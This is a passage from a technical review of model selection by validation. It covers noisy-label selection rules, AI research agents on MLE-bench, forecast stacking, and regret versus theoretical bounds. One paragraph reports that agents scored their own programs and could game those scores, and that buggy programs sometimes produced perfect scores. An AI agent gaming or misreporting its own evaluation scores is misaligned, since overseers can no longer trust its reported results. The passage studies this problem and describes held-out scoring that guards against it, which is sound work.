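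The rule has two serious weaknesses. It doesn't penalize a model that always predicts the same label, however bad, because such a model never disagrees with its copies. It also had higher regret on single datasets than 5-fold cross-validation (0.075 compared with 0.020) when the pool included all 19 configurations, some of them rigid.

The other weakness appears when label noise affects one class more than the other. If 10% of the zeros and 30% of the ones are flipped, candidates learn to output 1 only where its true probability exceeds two-thirds instead of one half. All the candidates make this mistake, so their copies agree, and validation on labels with the same noise does not detect it either. Nikolaou suggests penalizing departures from the majority of the candidates, which helped among the six flexible candidates. For a mixed pool and a single dataset, the paper still recommends cross-validation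 with a correction for the noise.

### Research agents that pick their own submission

AI research agents select models as part of a longer search. MLE-bench tests them on past Kaggle competitions, where they write and run programs that train models. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) studied agents on 22 of these tasks, with 24 hours and one GPU per attempt. An agent repeatedly revises its programs, scores each by 5-fold cross-validation and submits the one with the best score. The main outcome is the share of attempts that would have won a medal.

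Toledo and colleagues then found that choosing the final submission by test score, from the programs an agent had already found, would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. This is a considerable difference, since the best agent in the comparison won medals in about 47% of attempts. They also let the test score guide the whole search. For two of the four agents, this brought no improvement over using it only for the final choice. For the other two, which always revised the best-scoring program so far, the final choice accounted for more than 60% of the gain from using test scores throughout.

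These figures somewhat overstate the shortfall. The hypothetical choice is based on the same test sample that determines the medal, so it benefits partly from luck on that sample. A medal also depends on passing a leaderboard threshold, so a tiny difference in loss can determine whether a submission gets one.

Over a 24-hour period, one agent's validation results kept improving while its test results levelled off and then fell slightly. Bespoke Labs, which publishes a benchmark for such agents, shows a similar drop in a run of Claude Fable 5.1. At one point in that run, the leading submission had a worse hidden test score than an earlier submission.

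Toledo and colleagues called this overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, attributes most of it to unreliable scoring. Agents reported their own scores and could game them. Bugs in the programs sometimes produced perfect scores, and the software that read the scores made mistakes. Each program could also use its own random split, so a mediocre program might score highest because its split was easy. The search and the final choice also used the same validation data, which weakens the usual guarantee.

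AIRA2 uses one fixed data split for all programs. Agents train on 80% of the labelled data, a separate process scores their programs on a hidden 10%, and the last 10% is used only to choose the final submission. The common split makes comparisons more reliable, because much of the noise cancels when two programs are scored on the same examples.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the system on 30 MLE-bench tasks with eight GPUs, and measured the percentile each submission would have reached on the leaderboard. They reported that the new scoring raised this percentile by 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, although the averages in their results table differ by slightly more (15.0 and 19.7 points). The agents improved between 24 and 72 hours only with the new scoring, which selected submissions about 4 points below those chosen by test score.

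Their evidence against overfitting is that choosing the submission by its score on the search data worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched 10%. This is a fair test of reusing the search data, at least for searches of this length, though they expect that overfitting could still become a problem with more computation. The experiment does not show how much each of the other causes contributed, because the new protocol removed them all at once. Nagler's result also suggests caution about using the same split for every configuration, since changing the split each time sometimes improved selection.

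### An earlier test on forecasts

In 2023, Hasson and colleagues tested selection by validation on forecasts. They used six forecasting models and a family of stacks whose weights can vary by series, time step and quantile. Four penalties control how much the weights may vary. They chose the penalties on one period of data and then forecast the next. As a baseline, they used the earlier period to choose a single model. The table shows the loss for forecasts of the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, averaged over five runs.

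| Dataset | Best single model in hindsight | Single model chosen by validation | Selected stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elec | 0.0536 | 0.0560 | 0.0494 |
| Kaggle | 0.1193 | 0.1201 | 0.1663 |
| M4-daily | 0.0330 | 0.0332 | 0.0266 |
| Traf | 0.0987 | 0.0987 | 0.0940 |
| Wiki | 0.3311 | 0.3339 | 0.3187 |

On M4-daily, Traf and Wiki, the selected stack had the lowest loss of all the methods tested. On Elec, a stack without penalties had a lower loss, 0.0475. Since that stack belongs to the family, the selected stack's loss was at least 0.0019 above the lowest in the family.

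On the Kaggle dataset, the selected stack's loss was 38% higher than that of the single model chosen by validation. Selection may not be at fault, because validation compared the stacks only with each other and might have picked a single model if those had been included. When validation chose among single models, the chosen model's loss was about 4% above that of the best one on Elec and less than 1% above it on the other four datasets.

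### Measurements beside the bounds

For two of these studies, K and n1 are known well enough to compare the measured regret with the basic guarantee for the expected shortfall, √(log K/(2 n1)). The first two rows use Nagler's runs with accuracy as the measure and a single hold-out split, and give the regression's estimate of the average over the four learners. The last two rows use Nikolaou's first experiment with random flips. In that experiment the guarantee applies to the error on noisy labels, so the table divides the guarantee by 1 − 2ρ, the factor for two labels.

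| Setting | K | n1 | Measured regret | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagler's runs, n = 500 | 500 | 100 | 0.017 | 0.18 |
| Nagler's runs, n = 5,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.056 |
| Nikolaou, full validation set | at most 19 | 113–359 | 0.0031 | 0.11–0.29 |
| Nikolaou, 40 examples | at most 19 | 40 | 0.0094 | 0.32–0.48 |

The bounds exceed the measured shortfalls by a factor of about ten in Nagler's runs and by more than 30 in Nikolaou's. The bounds must also hold for lists of candidates built to mislead the selector. Real candidates share many of their errors, and some are so poor that they never come close to being selected.

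Even these comparisons are rough. In Nagler's experiments, the configurations were retrained before testing, which the guarantee does not cover, and the noisy test-set oracle inflates the measured regret. The first two rows also rely on a regression without interactions. In Nikolaou's experiment, one of the five datasets has ten labels instead of two, which makes its bound smaller.

Other results in these studies cannot be compared even roughly with the oracle inequalities. Some are reported as the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. This is estimated by averaging over pairs of examples, and pairs that share an example are not independent, so a guarantee for averages of independent losses does not apply. Log loss has no upper limit, so a guarantee that requires bounded losses does not cover it.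 Overtuning leaves out most of the candidates, whereas an oracle inequality compares the chosen model with the best of all of them.

Medal rates and leaderboard percentiles are not risks. In the first MLE-bench study, earlier scores also shaped the later programs, so K would have to count every program that the scores could have led to. AIRA2's final choice is much closer to the theory because the search does not use the last 10% of the data, and the system submits the chosen program's predictions without retraining on that data. For a bounded loss and independent examples, the guarantee would hold with K equal to the number of programs compared, although that number and n1 differ from task to task.

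Hasson and colleagues say that their stacking theorem does not apply directly to time series. Their validation period contains many series and time steps, but these depend on one another, so counting the forecasts would greatly overstate n1. The method also refits the models and the weights on later data before making the final forecast.
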